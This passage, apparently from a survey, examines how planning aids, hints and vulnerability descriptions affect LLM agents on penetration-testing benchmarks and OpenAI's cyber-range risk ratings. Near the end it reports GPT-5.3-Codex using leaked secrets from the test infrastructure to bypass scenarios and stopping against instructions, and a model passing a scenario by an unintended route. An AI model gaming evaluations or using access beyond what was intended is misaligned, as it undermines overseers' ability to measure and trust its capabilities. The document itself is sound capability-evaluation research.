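2. A person runs the commands that the model proposes and returns the output.
3. The model revises the tree and adds tasks for anything new in the output.
4. It lists the open tasks, picks the most promising one and explains how to do it.

Without the session that maintains the plan, PentestGPT completed 53.6% as many subtasks as the full version. Planning mattered, although this comparison removes the whole session and not just the tree.

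The tree exists only as text, so the model has to reproduce it correctly at each revision. *PentestGPT* describes a check that each revision changes only the lowest-level tasks, but *Guided Reasoning in LLM-Driven Penetration Testing Using Structured Attack Trees* (Nakano, Fayyazi and colleagues, 2025) reports that the system has no such function. *Towards Automated Penetration Testing* (2024) replaces the text with a structured to-do list, hypothesizing that a plan kept only as text leads the model to make things up. It also notes that PentestGPT's sessions consider only the last five exchanges. In one run, GPT-4o had lost the earlier finding that a machine offered remote login by the time it found the credentials.

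### A tree the model cannot rewrite

Nakano and colleagues keep the tree in ordinary program code, where the model cannot lose or rewrite it. They built it from 30 techniques in MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. They left out techniques that did not suit their exercises, such as those involving phishing, cloud services or hardware. Each technique has a description from the catalogue, a status, a space for findings and a list of techniques that may follow it, drawn from the related techniques the catalogue names.

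The model writes commands for the first technique, and a person runs them. The model then summarises the output and recommends whether to move on. Once the technique is complete, the program presents the permitted next steps and the model chooses one. After five invalid commands, the program marks the technique as failed, and the model returns to the previous choice with that option removed.

The tree contains a general method, and its only information about the machine under attack is what the agent has found. Like the fixed phases of other scaffolds, it counts as elicitation, but it still narrows the search because its designers have removed many techniques that these exercises do not need.

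### The comparison on ten machines

Nakano and colleagues compared the two kinds of tree on ten machines from HackTheBox, a training platform. They divided the solutions into 103 subtasks for scoring. The agent saw the 30 general techniques but not these subtasks.

| Model | Subtasks, own tree | Subtasks, fixed tree | Machines completed, own tree | Machines completed, fixed tree | Queries per subtask, own tree | Queries per subtask, fixed tree |
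|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 13.5% | 71.8% | 0 | 4 | 13 | 10 |
| Gemini 1.5 | 16.5% | 72.8% | 0 | 4 | 14 | 9 |
| GPT-4 | 75.7% | 78.6% | 5 | 5 | 19 | 7 |

Both weaker models got further with the fixed tree on all ten machines. If the type of tree made no difference, a result this one-sided would occur about 0.2% of the time for each model. GPT-4 gained only three subtasks, across two machines, and completed the same five machines with either tree.

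The paper contains several arithmetic errors, none of which changes the pattern. Its introduction gives an average of 77.4% for the fixed tree, but the three percentages average 74.4%, as in the results section. The fixed-tree results for individual machines add up to 75, 76 and 81 subtasks, but the table gives totals of 69, 70 and 75. The correct sums would put Llama-3-8B at 72.8% and Gemini 1.5 at 73.8%, each one subtask more than the published percentage implies.

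Nakano and colleagues write that PentestGPT needed 86.2%, 118.7% and 205.9% more queries than their system with the three models, but the averages in their table imply differences of roughly 30%, 56% and 171%. Averages per subtask also don't show how early the weaker models stopped. Gemini 1.5 made 231 counted queries with its own tree and 610 with the fixed one, because it got much further. GPT-4, the strongest model, is the better test of efficiency, since it got about equally far with both trees. Its total fell from 1,334 queries with its own tree to 530 with the fixed one.

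### Why the weaker models gained so much

The weaker models mostly got stuck in loops when they used their own trees. On one machine, Gemini 1.5 received the results of a network scan and then repeatedly asked for the same scan. Nakano and colleagues ended a run after three repetitive or unhelpful responses in a row, and counted queries only up to the last subtask completed. On at least five of the ten machines, Llama-3-8B made no further progress after its sixth query. With the fixed tree, the models got past this point, and the researchers saw no such loops.

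By METR's standard, going in circles looks like a spurious failure, since one general fix removed it on every machine. The 13.5% score therefore mainly reflects Llama-3-8B's inability to maintain PentestGPT's tree, which PentestGPT's developers had designed around more capable models. It is weak evidence of how well the model can carry out an individual step.

GPT-4 also had less room to improve. It had completed 78 of the 103 subtasks without the fixed tree, and many of the remaining 25 required knowledge that a general method like the tree could not supply. On the two hardest machines, GPT-4 stopped at 4 of 8 and 3 of 13 subtasks with either tree, and the weaker models stopped at the same numbers with the fixed tree. Nakano and colleagues attribute these failures to an obscure vulnerability that the models did not recognise and advanced tool features that they could not use.

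In both systems a person ran the commands, and this tester may also have affected the comparison. In the fixed-tree system, either the agent or the tester could update the status of a technique, and the prompt describes this as the tester's job. A tester who decided when a step was complete would have been doing some of the planning. The paper does not separate the tester's contribution from the tree's effect, and it gives a single result for each model and machine.

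### Weak models that cannot use advice

Guidance sometimes helps stronger models more than weaker ones. *Enhancing Linux Privilege Escalation Attack Capabilities of Local LLM Agents* (2026) tests agents that already have ordinary access to a machine and try to gain full control. Guidance raised GPT-4o's success rate from 42% to 67%. Among the smaller models, Qwen2.5 7B stayed at 8% and Llama 3.1 8B solved one more case. The percentages fit a set of 12 cases, so GPT-4o probably went from five solved cases to eight, and Llama 3.1 8B from one to two.

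The paper's explanation is that the small models lacked the knowledge to act on the guidance. When the researchers also retrieved reference material for them and gave their prompts more structure, both small models matched GPT-4o. Llama-3-8B presumably did well with Nakano and colleagues' tree because it already knew enough to write commands for most of the steps and mainly needed help moving on to the next one. How much a plan helps a model therefore depends on whether planning is its main difficulty, which its general strength only roughly predicts.

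### Do stronger models still need a plan?

Several of PentestGPT's developers later tested five existing systems with different models in *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?* (Deng, Liu and colleagues, 2026). The systems solved between 27% and 39% of 104 web security exercises with GPT-4o, and between 40% and 49% with GPT-5. Deng and colleagues conclude that many design features only compensate for the limits of older models, and that the benefits of these features fade quickly as models improve.

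Their numbers support a weaker conclusion. The gap between the best and worst systems shrank by about half relative to the lowest score, but in percentage points it fell only from 12 to 9. They also report that the gap on PentestGPT's 13 practice machines narrowed from two machines to one, but this excludes Cochise, a system specialised in Windows company networks, which completed four machines with either model. With Cochise included, the gap grew from two machines to four. *Cochise* (2026), which describes that system, accepts that simple scaffolds may be enough for the strongest models, but argues that elaborate ones will still be useful for the smaller models that organisations choose for cost or privacy.

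A better test comes from experiments with PentestGPT v2, a new system that its developers built up one component at a time. All the results below use GPT-5.2 with extended thinking. GOAD is a cyber range with five machines.

| Set-up | Web exercises solved, of 104 | Practice machines completed, of 13 | GOAD machines compromised, of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original PentestGPT | 53% | 8 | 1 |
| Simple loop with a command line | 54% | 8 | 2 |
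| Loop plus tool interfaces and reference material | 68% | 9 | 2 |
| The above plus a difficulty-guided tree | 77% | 11 | 3 |
| The above plus a separate memory | 85% | 12 | 4 |

The original PentestGPT, with its model-written tree, did no better than a simple loop. The two differ in more than the tree, so the comparison is not exact, but a strong model evidently gained little from the 2023 design. The new tree added nine percentage points on the web exercises and two practice machines. Unlike the old tree, it includes rules for when to give up on a line of attack.

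For each branch of the tree, the program calculates a difficulty score:

difficulty = 0.3H + 0.3(1 − E) + 0.2C + 0.2(1 − S)

H is the model's estimate of the remaining steps, scaled from 0 to 1 relative to the other branches. E is the strength of the evidence that the branch will work, C is the share of the model's context window already in use, and S is the success rate on the branch so far. If H is 0.8, E is 0.5, C is 0.4 and S is 0.25, the score is 0.62. The agent gathers more information if the score is above 0.6 and attacks if it is below 0.3. The model decides if the score is in between. If a branch still scores above 0.8 after three attempts, the program abandons it.

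With these rules, the new system switched paths after an average of 5.1 steps on the 13 practice machines, compared with 12.4 for the original PentestGPT, and explored more than twice as many branches. The rules can also make the system abandon a path it needs. The only machine it failed to complete required an attack on an undocumented protocol, but the program abandoned that branch after three unsuccessful attempts because difficult and hopeless paths get the same score.

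The gains show that a supplied method can still help a strong model when the method handles decisions the model makes badly. But Deng and colleagues have an interest in their own system's success, and they added its components in only one order, so the tree might have contributed less without the tool interfaces, or more if the memory had been added first.

### A planner outside the model

Classical planning, a much older branch of artificial intelligence, leaves less of the planning to the language model. A classical planner represents the situation as a set of facts. Each action has preconditions, which must be true before the action, and effects, which the action adds to the facts. In the earlier puzzle, opening the locked document has the precondition "password known" and the effect "flag known". The planner can keep track of long chains of such actions, but it normally needs the effects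 of every action specified in advance, and a penetration tester does not know what a scan will find until it has finished.

Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Penetration Testing with LLM Agents and Classical Planning*, fill this gap with a language model. Their system, CheckMate, works in a loop:

1. The planner starts from the known facts and finds every action that it can reach.
2. It lists the first step towards each of them, and the model chooses one.
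3. An agent carries out the step.
4. The planner adds the effects to its facts. If it could not predict them, the model reads the output and translates it into new facts.

The loop ends when the system reaches its goal or has no actions left. As in Nakano and colleagues' tree, the model may choose only from a list, but CheckMate recalculates that list from what the agent has found instead of using fixed links between techniques.

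Wang and colleagues tested CheckMate against Claude Code (Anthropic's general-purpose coding agent, running Claude Sonnet 4.5) on 120 small systems with known vulnerabilities. CheckMate gained user-level access in 88% of its attempts, and they report that it improved success rates by over 20%. On 20 tasks that both could solve, CheckMate cost 53% less and took 54% less time. In a repeated test, CheckMate solved every task in all three attempts, while Claude Code solved 75% of them in all three.

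Part of the improvement comes from the knowledge in CheckMate's predefined actions, which include the right tools and the structure of their commands. Wang and colleagues therefore also tested Claude Code on 20 tasks with either a searchable collection of more than 14,000 tool descriptions or a structured plan that it maintained in a file. Both could make the agent more efficient, but CheckMate was the cheapest and fastest. All the set-ups obtained remote access at least once in three runs, presumably on each task. So for tasks within a strong model's reach, the external planner mostly made success cheaper and more reliable, a benefit that would be almost invisible if only the best of three attempts counted.

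### Teams of planners and executors

A scaffold can also assign the plan and the individual steps to different agents. In *D-CIPHER* (Udeshi, Shao and colleagues, 2025), a planner explores the task and hands over one piece of work at a time. An executor with an empty memory carries out each piece and returns a summary, much as AutoPenBench's assisted agent reported to a person after each subtask. D-CIPHER solved nine of Cybench's 40 tasks (22.5%), one more than the best unguided agents among the four scaffolds that Zhang and colleagues compared.

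Udeshi and colleagues also ran a version without the planner, in which one executor attempted the whole task. They describe a task that this version failed and the full system solved. A single task is weak evidence, given how much results vary between runs.

A larger comparison gives little support to elaborate teams of agents. Peng and colleagues ran 13 specialised systems with the same model, DeepSeek-Chat-v3.2, and three of the top six on easy and medium tasks used a single agent. Two general coding agents with simple prompts scored 72 and 69, better than most of the specialised systems. General advice can also be harmful when it does not fit the target. One system's score rose from 42 to 57 when the researchers removed its knowledge base, because the retrieved material had misled it.

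The quality of the plan may matter more than the number of agents. *Pen-Strategist* (2026) gives an existing agent, AutoPentester, a model trained to choose a strategy. Subtask completion rose by 21.8%, and failures from choosing the wrong strategy fell from four to two. Another model, trained to choose the next step, added 11.5%.

### Two generations of PentestGPT

*Big Enough to Break Out* (Lovelace, Berryman and colleagues, 2026) compares the original PentestGPT with its newest successor on three public practice machines. The original ran with Kimi K2.5, a model anyone can download, and a person typed its commands. The successor ran on its own with Claude Opus 4.8. One instance of the model selects a task and another carries it out, while an ordinary program checks the plan and stores the results.

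The old system completed the easiest machine in all five attempts but never finished the other two. It reached 7 of 14 subtasks on one of them, and 9 and 7 of 14 in two attempts at the other. The new system completed every subtask on both machines in all its runs. Because the model and the scaffold changed together, this comparison doesn't show how much each contributed. Published solutions for all three machines may also have been in the models' training data.

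Lovelace and colleagues read the logs of the old system's three unfinished runs and found that the agent usually had the information it needed but did not act on it. In one run, it found the file that revealed a password but misread the clue. It then spent about ten cycles guessing passwords, and the tree recorded the agent's progress but did not make it change direction.

The researchers gave both systems a record of what they had already examined, to test whether better memory would help. The record did not improve either system's success rate. They tested the old system with it only on the easiest machine, where it nearly tripled the reasoning time per cycle. The new system never repeated earlier work on these machines even without the record, so the experiment could not show whether the record would help on a longer task.

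Three further runs on a longer target called Enigma, with the newer Claude Opus 5, show that a strong model can still plan badly. In each run, the planner used all 60 of its decisions without gaining access and created between 56 and 59 tasks, almost all for gathering information or testing. Two of the runs included no attempt at an attack. The planner retained its earlier results but kept dividing the same parts of the target into smaller tasks. A tree like Nakano and colleagues' would prevent this, since the model cannot add tasks to it. It would not necessarily produce a successful attack, because on their two hardest machines no model got further with the fixed tree than GPT-4 had with its own tree.

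## OpenAI's cyber range: hints and partial solution code

An agent can get stuck because it doesn't know the next step, or because it knows the step but can't carry it out. The *OpenAI o3 and o4-mini System Card* (OpenAI, 2025), which covers the abilities and safety tests of two reasoning models released in April 2025, describes a test that helps separate these causes. OpenAI ran its models on simulated networks with no help, with a rough plan, and with part of the solution already written as code.

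### Two networks and three conditions

The first network imitates a small online shop, and the agent has to retrieve sensitive information from the shop's cloud storage. The second has only two Linux machines. The agent starts on one and has to read protected information on the other. OpenAI deliberately made the second network easier and compares it to a CTF. Even on the shop network, each step uses a known method that a model should sometimes manage in isolation. The task is hard because the agent must find the weaknesses itself, exploit them in real software and work out the order of the steps.

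The three conditions differ in what the agent receives at the start:

- Goal only: the objective and a login key.
- Rough plan: an outline of how to reach the goal, which names the relevant parts of the network and their approximate order.
- Solver code: part of a program that solves the task.

In terms of the earlier puzzle, the plan helps with order and location. The code is a partial solution and presumably also shows which weaknesses to use. No condition includes the name of a weakness but leaves the agent to write the attack.

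OpenAI ran 30 trials per condition on the shop network and 16 on the smaller one. It scored the first two conditions by pass@12 and the solver-code condition by pass@1. Besides o3 and o4-mini, it tested older models (GPT-4o, o1 and o3-mini) and versions of the new models that it had trained not to refuse requests.

| Network | Goal only | Rough plan | Solver code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online shop | No model finished | No model finished | o3 and o4-mini finished |
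| Two machines | No model finished | No model finished | o3, o4-mini, o1 and o3-mini finished |

The difference in measures favours the plan, so it does not explain this result. One success in 12 attempts would have counted with the plan, but every attempt failed. When given the code, o3 and o4-mini solved the shop network with what OpenAI calls "reasonably high accuracy" in single attempts.

### Where the agents got stuck

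The plan did help o3 and o4-mini reach more milestones on both networks. OpenAI repeated the test with a newer system and gave more detail in the system card for ChatGPT agent (July 2025). Without help, the models found the shop's main servers but rarely got further. With the plan, they reliably found a login page and its credentials, but failed to find a way to run their own code on the web server. In the April test, o3 and o4-mini had got past this step only with the solver code.

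The plan had already told the agents which parts of the network mattered and in what order, so their remaining difficulty was carrying out the steps. More planning help of the same kind would probably not have been enough. To carry out a step, an agent had to find the exact weakness in the right server and then exploit it, and the solver code may have helped with both. A fourth condition that only named the weakness would have shown which was harder.

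On the shop network, the older models struggled even when given the solver code, and did not always read it properly. OpenAI attributes the success of o3 and o4-mini partly to their ability to stay focused on the objective and to run complex commands through the encrypted connection into the network. Some of the older models' failures may therefore resemble GPT-4o's missing newline in Cybench, where the obstacle was using a tool rather than solving the security task.

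### What 30 failures can rule out

When every run fails, the estimate of pass@12 is zero, but the true success rate may be higher. If the agent succeeds with probability p in each run, all 30 runs fail with probability (1 − p)^30. The highest p that would still produce 30 failures at least 5% of the time follows from

(1 − p)^30 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/30) ≈ 9.5%

At that rate, 12 attempts would include at least one success with probability

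1 − (1 − 0.095)^12 ≈ 70%

So 30 failures are compatible with a model that would usually finish the task if it had 12 attempts. The 16 runs on the smaller network rule out even less, because the upper bound is about 17% per run, or 89% over 12 attempts.

These are the highest rates the results reasonably allow, and the true rates are probably lower. OpenAI tested several versions of the new models, and all of them failed without solver code. If two versions had the same success rate, their 60 combined failures on the shop network would lower the upper bound to 4.9% per run and 45% for 12 attempts. The unguided runs there also ended far from the goal, so a rate near the upper bound is unlikely.

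OpenAI's usual method for confidence intervals, the bootstrap, would not show this uncertainty. It draws new samples from the observed attempts and measures how much the success rate varies between them. If every observed attempt failed, every new sample contains only failures, and the interval runs from zero to zero. OpenAI warns that its intervals can be too narrow when the success rate is close to 0% or 100% and there are few attempts.

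In July 2025, for example, ChatGPT agent failed all 16 unguided runs on the smaller network. For the GPT-5 system card in August, OpenAI ran it 30 times and it succeeded once, the first unguided finish in the published results. OpenAI attributes the change to the larger number of runs. This is plausible, since an agent that succeeds once in 30 runs on average would fail 16 in a row about 58% of the time. By the formula of Chen and colleagues, the one success in 30 runs raised pass@12, the main measure, from zero to 40%.

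### Milestones that were hard to detect

OpenAI used milestones to measure partial progress, which should be more informative than giving every failed run a zero. It searched the record of each run for signs that the agent had reached a milestone. This works well for a randomly generated password, which an agent is very unlikely to produce without finding it, but less well for events that may leave no distinctive text, such as gaining the ability to run code on a server. OpenAI omitted some necessary milestones for this reason. It calls the analysis a rough measure of progress that captures neither the full sequence of actions nor the differences in difficulty between milestones.

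An agent could therefore reach every milestone and still fail the task. On the smaller network, o4-mini reached every recorded milestone without help but did not properly exploit the last weakness, a step the task depended on. An evaluator who saw only the milestones would miss this failure.

A milestone can also give credit for a step the agent skipped. ChatGPT agent identified a username on the shop's web server more often than the other models, but OpenAI thinks it probably guessed the name instead of breaking into the server where it could have found it. If so, the agent reached more milestones without getting closer to the goal.

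### From the test to a risk rating

OpenAI uses such results to rate its models under its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy for measuring dangerous capabilities and deciding on safeguards. Under the framework, a model has High capability in cybersecurity if it removes bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations. It could do so by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities that matter in practice.

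OpenAI had two main reasons for not rating o3 and o4-mini High. In the range test, neither model could finish either network without solver code, so OpenAI concluded that they did not pose a high risk of autonomous operations. The other reason was their performance on professional-level CTFs, of which o3 solved 59% and o4-mini 41% in 12 attempts.

The inference from solver code to the rating is reasonable. High capability is defined in terms of automation, and a person who supplies part of a working attack has done some of the work that the model would have to automate, though whether success with help should count towards a threshold is a separate question. The use of failures as evidence is weaker. OpenAI describes its results as lower bounds because better scaffolds, longer runs or further training could reveal more capability, so a failure doesn't show that the model lacks a capability.

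Outside tests by Pattern Labs, a security company, gave the rating some support. On the company's own tasks, o3 solved 16 of 19 easy challenges, 7 of 13 medium ones and none of the four hard ones. Pattern Labs concluded that o3 would give only limited help to a moderately skilled attacker.

### From more help to more networks

OpenAI kept the range in its later system cards, but first dropped the solver code and then stopped reporting runs with a plan. Over the same period, it added new scenarios, each with its own network and goal.

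| New model | System card | Scenarios | Help tested | Finished with the goal only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | 2 | Plan, solver code | 0 |
| ChatGPT agent | July 2025 | 2 | Plan, solver code | 0 |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | August 2025 | 5 | Plan | 1 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | 9 | None reported | 6 |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | December 2025 | 11 | None reported | 8 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | February 2026 | 15 | None in the scored runs | 12 |

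The November count includes one scenario without a result and one that OpenAI marked as partly solved. The newer results cover more scenarios, show which tasks a model can finish, and are easier to compare with a risk threshold. However, they reveal less about why a model fails than the original conditions, which showed where in a task it got stuck.

OpenAI removed the solver-code condition in August 2025 because it had made the task too easy. It kept the plan condition but scored it by pass@1 instead of pass@12, so the results with a plan are not directly comparable with those from April. gpt-5-thinking, the larger of the two GPT-5 models tested, finished no scenario unguided, but with a plan it occasionally finished two of the easier ones. The smaller gpt-5-thinking-mini finished the two-machine network in two of 30 unguided runs and finished it consistently when given a plan. It was also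 the first model to finish the shop network, which it did with a plan.

On the two-machine network, then, gpt-5-thinking-mini could carry out the steps in the plan but rarely found the way alone, so execution was no longer its main obstacle. OpenAI says the gap between the GPT-5 models is likely because gpt-5-thinking typically made shorter runs. The unguided results alone are weak evidence of a gap, because even if the models had the same success rate, both successes would come from the same model about half the time.

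OpenAI still did not rate the GPT-5 models High. It argued that the two-machine network did not require much depth of skill, and it again cited the amount of help needed, which was considerable for gpt-5-thinking-mini in the other scenarios.

### Passing without a plan

GPT-5.1-Codex-Max compromised the shop network in November 2025, apparently without help. OpenAI reports that GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-Codex had failed there. GPT-5-Codex is a version of GPT-5 for programming that OpenAI had introduced two months earlier in its *Addendum to GPT-5 system card* (2025). OpenAI attributes much of the improvement to compaction, which lets a model continue a task across several context windows instead of stopping when one is full. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max could use up to ten windows.

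Results from Irregular, the new name of Pattern Labs, fit this explanation. Irregular did not make full use of compaction in its tests, and it found GPT-5.1-Codex-Max similar to GPT-5 or slightly weaker. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max solved 9 of 17 medium challenges, while GPT-5 solved 11. Compaction counts as elicitation because it gives the agent no information about the solution, but it may still have achieved what no plan had done for o3. UK AISI has studied the effect of longer runs more directly, on its own ranges.

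By this time OpenAI had also changed the scoring so that a model passed a scenario if at least one of 16 runs succeeded. Under this rule, an agent that succeeds once gets the same result as one that succeeds every time. An agent with a 5% chance of success per run would pass about 56% of the time, so its result could easily change if OpenAI repeated the test.

Small differences in this score mean little, as the next model's results show. In OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025), GPT-5.2-Codex passed 8 of 11 scenarios and the older GPT-5.1-Codex-Max passed 9, although OpenAI considered the newer model its most capable in cybersecurity. GPT-5.2-Codex failed two scenarios that the older model had passed. It passed one that the older model had failed, Leaked Token, but by a route the designers had not intended.

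OpenAI then closed that route, and GPT-5.3-Codex failed the corrected version. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) credits the earlier success to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in its text, but the results table and the December addendum credit GPT-5.2-Codex.

### The first High rating

GPT-5.3-Codex passed 12 of the 15 scenarios and became the first model that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI based this decision on the range, professional CTFs and CVE-Bench, a public set of vulnerabilities in real web applications that it used to measure consistency. Earlier models had missed the threshold on at least one of these three tests. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex was High, but it could no longer rule this out and chose the higher rating as a precaution. This reasoning avoids the weakness in the April 2025 argument because it does not rely on failures to show that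 a capability is absent.

OpenAI still gave some help in one of the new scenarios, which requires the agent to analyse a modified program and attack the server that runs it. Earlier models solved it only when OpenAI gave them the memory addresses that the attack needed, while GPT-5.3-Codex found a way to solve it without them. The addresses are a hint about content and leave the rest of the attack to the agent, so they provide the kind of intermediate condition that the 2025 test lacked. The earlier models' results suggest that they could carry out the rest of the attack but could not extract the addresses from the program.

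Unguided results also depended on a flaw in the test environment. In two scenarios, GPT-5.3-Codex found secrets in a logging service in OpenAI's test infrastructure and used them to bypass the intended problem. After OpenAI fixed the flaw, the model solved one scenario as intended but failed the other.

Even a test without hints can include some help. When GPT-5.3-Codex stopped early in Irregular's tests, often because it gave up or requested hints, contrary to its instructions, Irregular resumed the run. This is the same kind of help as "keep looking" in AutoPenBench. The model solved none of the scenarios in CyScenarioBench, Irregular's separate test of multi-stage attacks.

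OpenAI has continued to apply the High rating to newer models. Its *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) describes the first general-purpose model with safeguards for High cyber capability, and its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treats all three models in that family as High. The GPT-5.5 Instant card still lists the cyber range alongside CTFs and CVE-Bench.

GPT-5.3-Codex had already passed 80% of the scenarios in OpenAI's cyber range, so harder tests from outside OpenAI now leave more room to measure progress. According to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest member of the GPT-5.6 family, solved 7 of the 11 scenarios in Irregular's CyScenarioBench but only 19 of the 197 challenges in its FrontierCyber test.

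## Vulnerability descriptions as hints

OpenAI's range test had no condition in which the agent was told the weakness but had to work out the attack itself. *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (Fang, Bindu and colleagues, 2024) had tested this kind of help a year earlier. A one-day vulnerability is already public, but the system's owner has not yet patched it. Fang and colleagues collected 15 of them in open-source software, 14 from the CVE catalogue, and gave a GPT-4 agent a browser, a terminal and web search. With the public description, the agent exploited 13 of the 15 (87%) in at least one of five attempts. Without the description, it exploited one (7%). Nine other models exploited none, even with the description.

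### Finding a weakness and using it

An agent without a description has to do two things:

P(success) = P(finds the weakness) × P(exploits it once found)

A description raises the agent's chance of finding the vulnerability to nearly 1, so comparing results with and without one should show how much of the difficulty lies in the search. Fang and colleagues conclude that finding a vulnerability is harder than exploiting it. However, they also report that without descriptions, the agent identified the right vulnerability in five of 15 cases and exploited only one of those five. At the 87% success rate it had with descriptions, it would have exploited about four.

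The number of attempts may explain this. The agent knew the weakness in all five attempts when it had a description, but without one it may have found the weakness in only one attempt, leaving one chance to exploit it. Single attempts with a description succeeded 40% of the time. At that rate, five single chances would produce at most one success about 34% of the time, so the result is still consistent with the search being the main obstacle.

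The agent also searched poorly. It took an average of 24.3 actions with the description and 21.3 without it, so it did not search longer when the task was harder. It typically picked one type of attack and tried variations of it without going back to consider others. A scaffold that made it switch might have found more vulnerabilities, so the 7% success rate reflects how this agent searched more than the limits of GPT-4.

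A split as one-sided as 13 to 1 would occur less than 0.2% of the time if descriptions made no difference, by the calculation used above for Cybench. The size of the effect is much less certain. With 15 vulnerabilities, the 95% intervals for the success rate run from about 60% to 98% with the description and from nearly zero to 32% without it. The sample is also not random, because the researchers kept only vulnerabilities they could reproduce. Memory of published attacks probably played a small part, since the agent exploited nine of the 11 vulnerabilities that appeared after GPT-4's training data ended.

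In a survey cited by Erdem (2026) in *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?*, most studies of this kind ran each model between one and ten times. Erdem ran four models 100 times each against a single target, and complete successes ranged from 25 to 85 per model. Even with 100 runs, a success rate near 50% is uncertain by about 10 percentage points in either direction.

### CyberGym: from the code to the patch

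Later benchmarks add information in several steps and use many more vulnerabilities. *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) uses 1,507 vulnerabilities from 188 software projects, all of them memory errors, in which a program reads or writes memory it should not. The agent has to write an input that crashes the vulnerable version of the program but not the patched version. The benchmark has four levels of information, and each adds to the one before.

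| Level | What the agent receives | Comparable real situation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The vulnerable code | Looking for unknown weaknesses |
| 1 | A short description of the weakness | Reading a public report that has no working example |
| 2 | The crash trace, which lists the functions, files and lines involved | Reading a complete report that gives the exact location |
| 3 | The patch and the patched code | Studying a fix that many users have not yet installed |

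GPT-4.1, in a general coding scaffold called OpenHands, succeeded on 3.5% of the tasks at level 0 and 9.4% at level 1, which adds only a short description of the vulnerability. The median description has 24 words, while the median project has about 387,000 lines of code. Wang and colleagues report that adding the trace and the patch raised the rate much further.

The description seems to have helped less with newer vulnerabilities. Of the 142 that appeared after GPT-4.1's training data ended, the agent reproduced five at level 0 and eight at level 1. If the description had helped as much as it did with older vulnerabilities, the agent would have reproduced about 14 at level 1. The agent may have remembered something about the older ones, but chance could also explain the difference, and three other models did about equally well on old and new vulnerabilities at level 1.

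Even with a description, this agent failed more than 90% of the tasks. Success depended heavily on the length of the input it had to write. When the reference input was longer than 100 bytes, as it is for about two thirds of the benchmark, even the stronger Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded only around 10% of the time. Longer inputs are usually needed when the program checks a complicated file format before it reaches the faulty code. Knowing where the fault is does not enable an agent to write an input that passes those checks, just as the rough plan in OpenAI's range did not enable the agents to carry out its steps.

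The scoring also makes level 0 look harder than discovery is. The agent may look for any weakness but gets credit only for a crash that one particular patch prevents, so it scores zero if it finds a different weakness. During the benchmark runs, agents produced 759 inputs that crashed even the patched programs, and some of these exposed previously unreported vulnerabilities. When Wang and colleagues let agents search the current versions of 431 projects freely, GPT-4.1 found 7 new vulnerabilities and GPT-5 found 22, with 4 in common.

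These models date from 2025, and stronger ones may gain more or less from each level. Developers now report CyberGym results in the system cards of the Claude, Kimi and GLM models. The benchmark's standard setting is level 1, so these scores normally come from agents that were told what was wrong with the program. Its successor, *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026), has 920 vulnerabilities and covers finding, demonstrating and repairing them.

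### BountyBench: how success rises with each piece of information

*BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), from the group behind Cybench, uses 40 vulnerabilities for which organisations had paid rewards of $10 to $30,485. The agent always has the code and the running system, if there is one. It receives one of four amounts of information about the vulnerability: nothing, its general category, the category and the title of the original report, or the full report. With no information, the agent may find any of the recorded vulnerabilities in that version of the system.

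Eight agents had up to three attempts per task:

| Agent | No information | Full report |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) | 5.0% | 57.5% |
| OpenAI Codex CLI (o3) | 12.5% | 47.5% |
| OpenAI Codex CLI (o4-mini) | 5.0% | 32.5% |
| Cybench-style scaffold (o3) | 0% | 37.5% |
| Cybench-style scaffold (GPT-4.1) | 0% | 55.0% |
| Cybench-style scaffold (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 2.5% | 40.0% |
| Cybench-style scaffold (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) | 5.0% | 67.5% |
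| Cybench-style scaffold (DeepSeek-R1) | 2.5% | 37.5% |

The average success rate rose from about 4% with no information (13 successes in 320 combinations of agent and task) to 47% with the most information (150 successes). The rise was slow at first. With no information, only Codex CLI with o3 had a success rate clearly above zero. With the category, Claude 3.7 Sonnet in the Cybench-style scaffold did too. The title, a single line of text, brought all eight agents clearly above zero.

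The category appears more helpful when results are measured by reward. The total that the agents would have earned rose from $9,700 to $18,705 when they knew the category, although two of the eight agents would have earned less. These totals count a vulnerability once for every agent that found it. When each vulnerability is counted only once, the total rose from $5,825 to $8,830, an increase of about half. A few large rewards can shift these totals, so they are a poor measure of how many vulnerabilities were found.

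In the last step, the agent receives the full report and the script that will check its attack. It can run this script to test the attack before submitting. It may also receive details that the attack needs, such as the identifier of a particular record. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which did best with the full report, tested its attack before submission in 20 of its 27 successful runs. Some of the final rise therefore comes from having a clear target and a way to check the result, not only from information about the weakness.

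A hint can also help an agent find more hints. One report title contained the vulnerability's official number, which Claude Code used to find a public explanation online before solving the task. Fang and colleagues' agent also had web search, so the descriptions it was given may have served partly as search terms.

The category is an unusual hint because an agent could replace it by trying every category. Zhang and colleagues note that fewer than 1,000 exist. Codex CLI with o3 cost roughly $2.40 per task in this condition and earned an average of $166. Trying all 27 categories in the benchmark would cost about $66 per task, but trying 1,000 would cost around $2,400. The search would therefore be profitable only if the agent could narrow the list first, and it would still have to recognise false alarms. No comparable list exists for report titles, which are specific to one weakness.

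As agents improve, evaluators can make the same 40 tasks harder by removing information, instead of writing new tasks. Agents often tied when given little information and differed more when given more. Their ranking may also depend on how much information they get. Codex CLI with o3 came first with no information and fourth with the full report, while GPT-4.1 scored zero with no information and came third with the full report. With 40 tasks, most of these differences between agents could be due to chance.

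### CVE-Bench: when the description does not help

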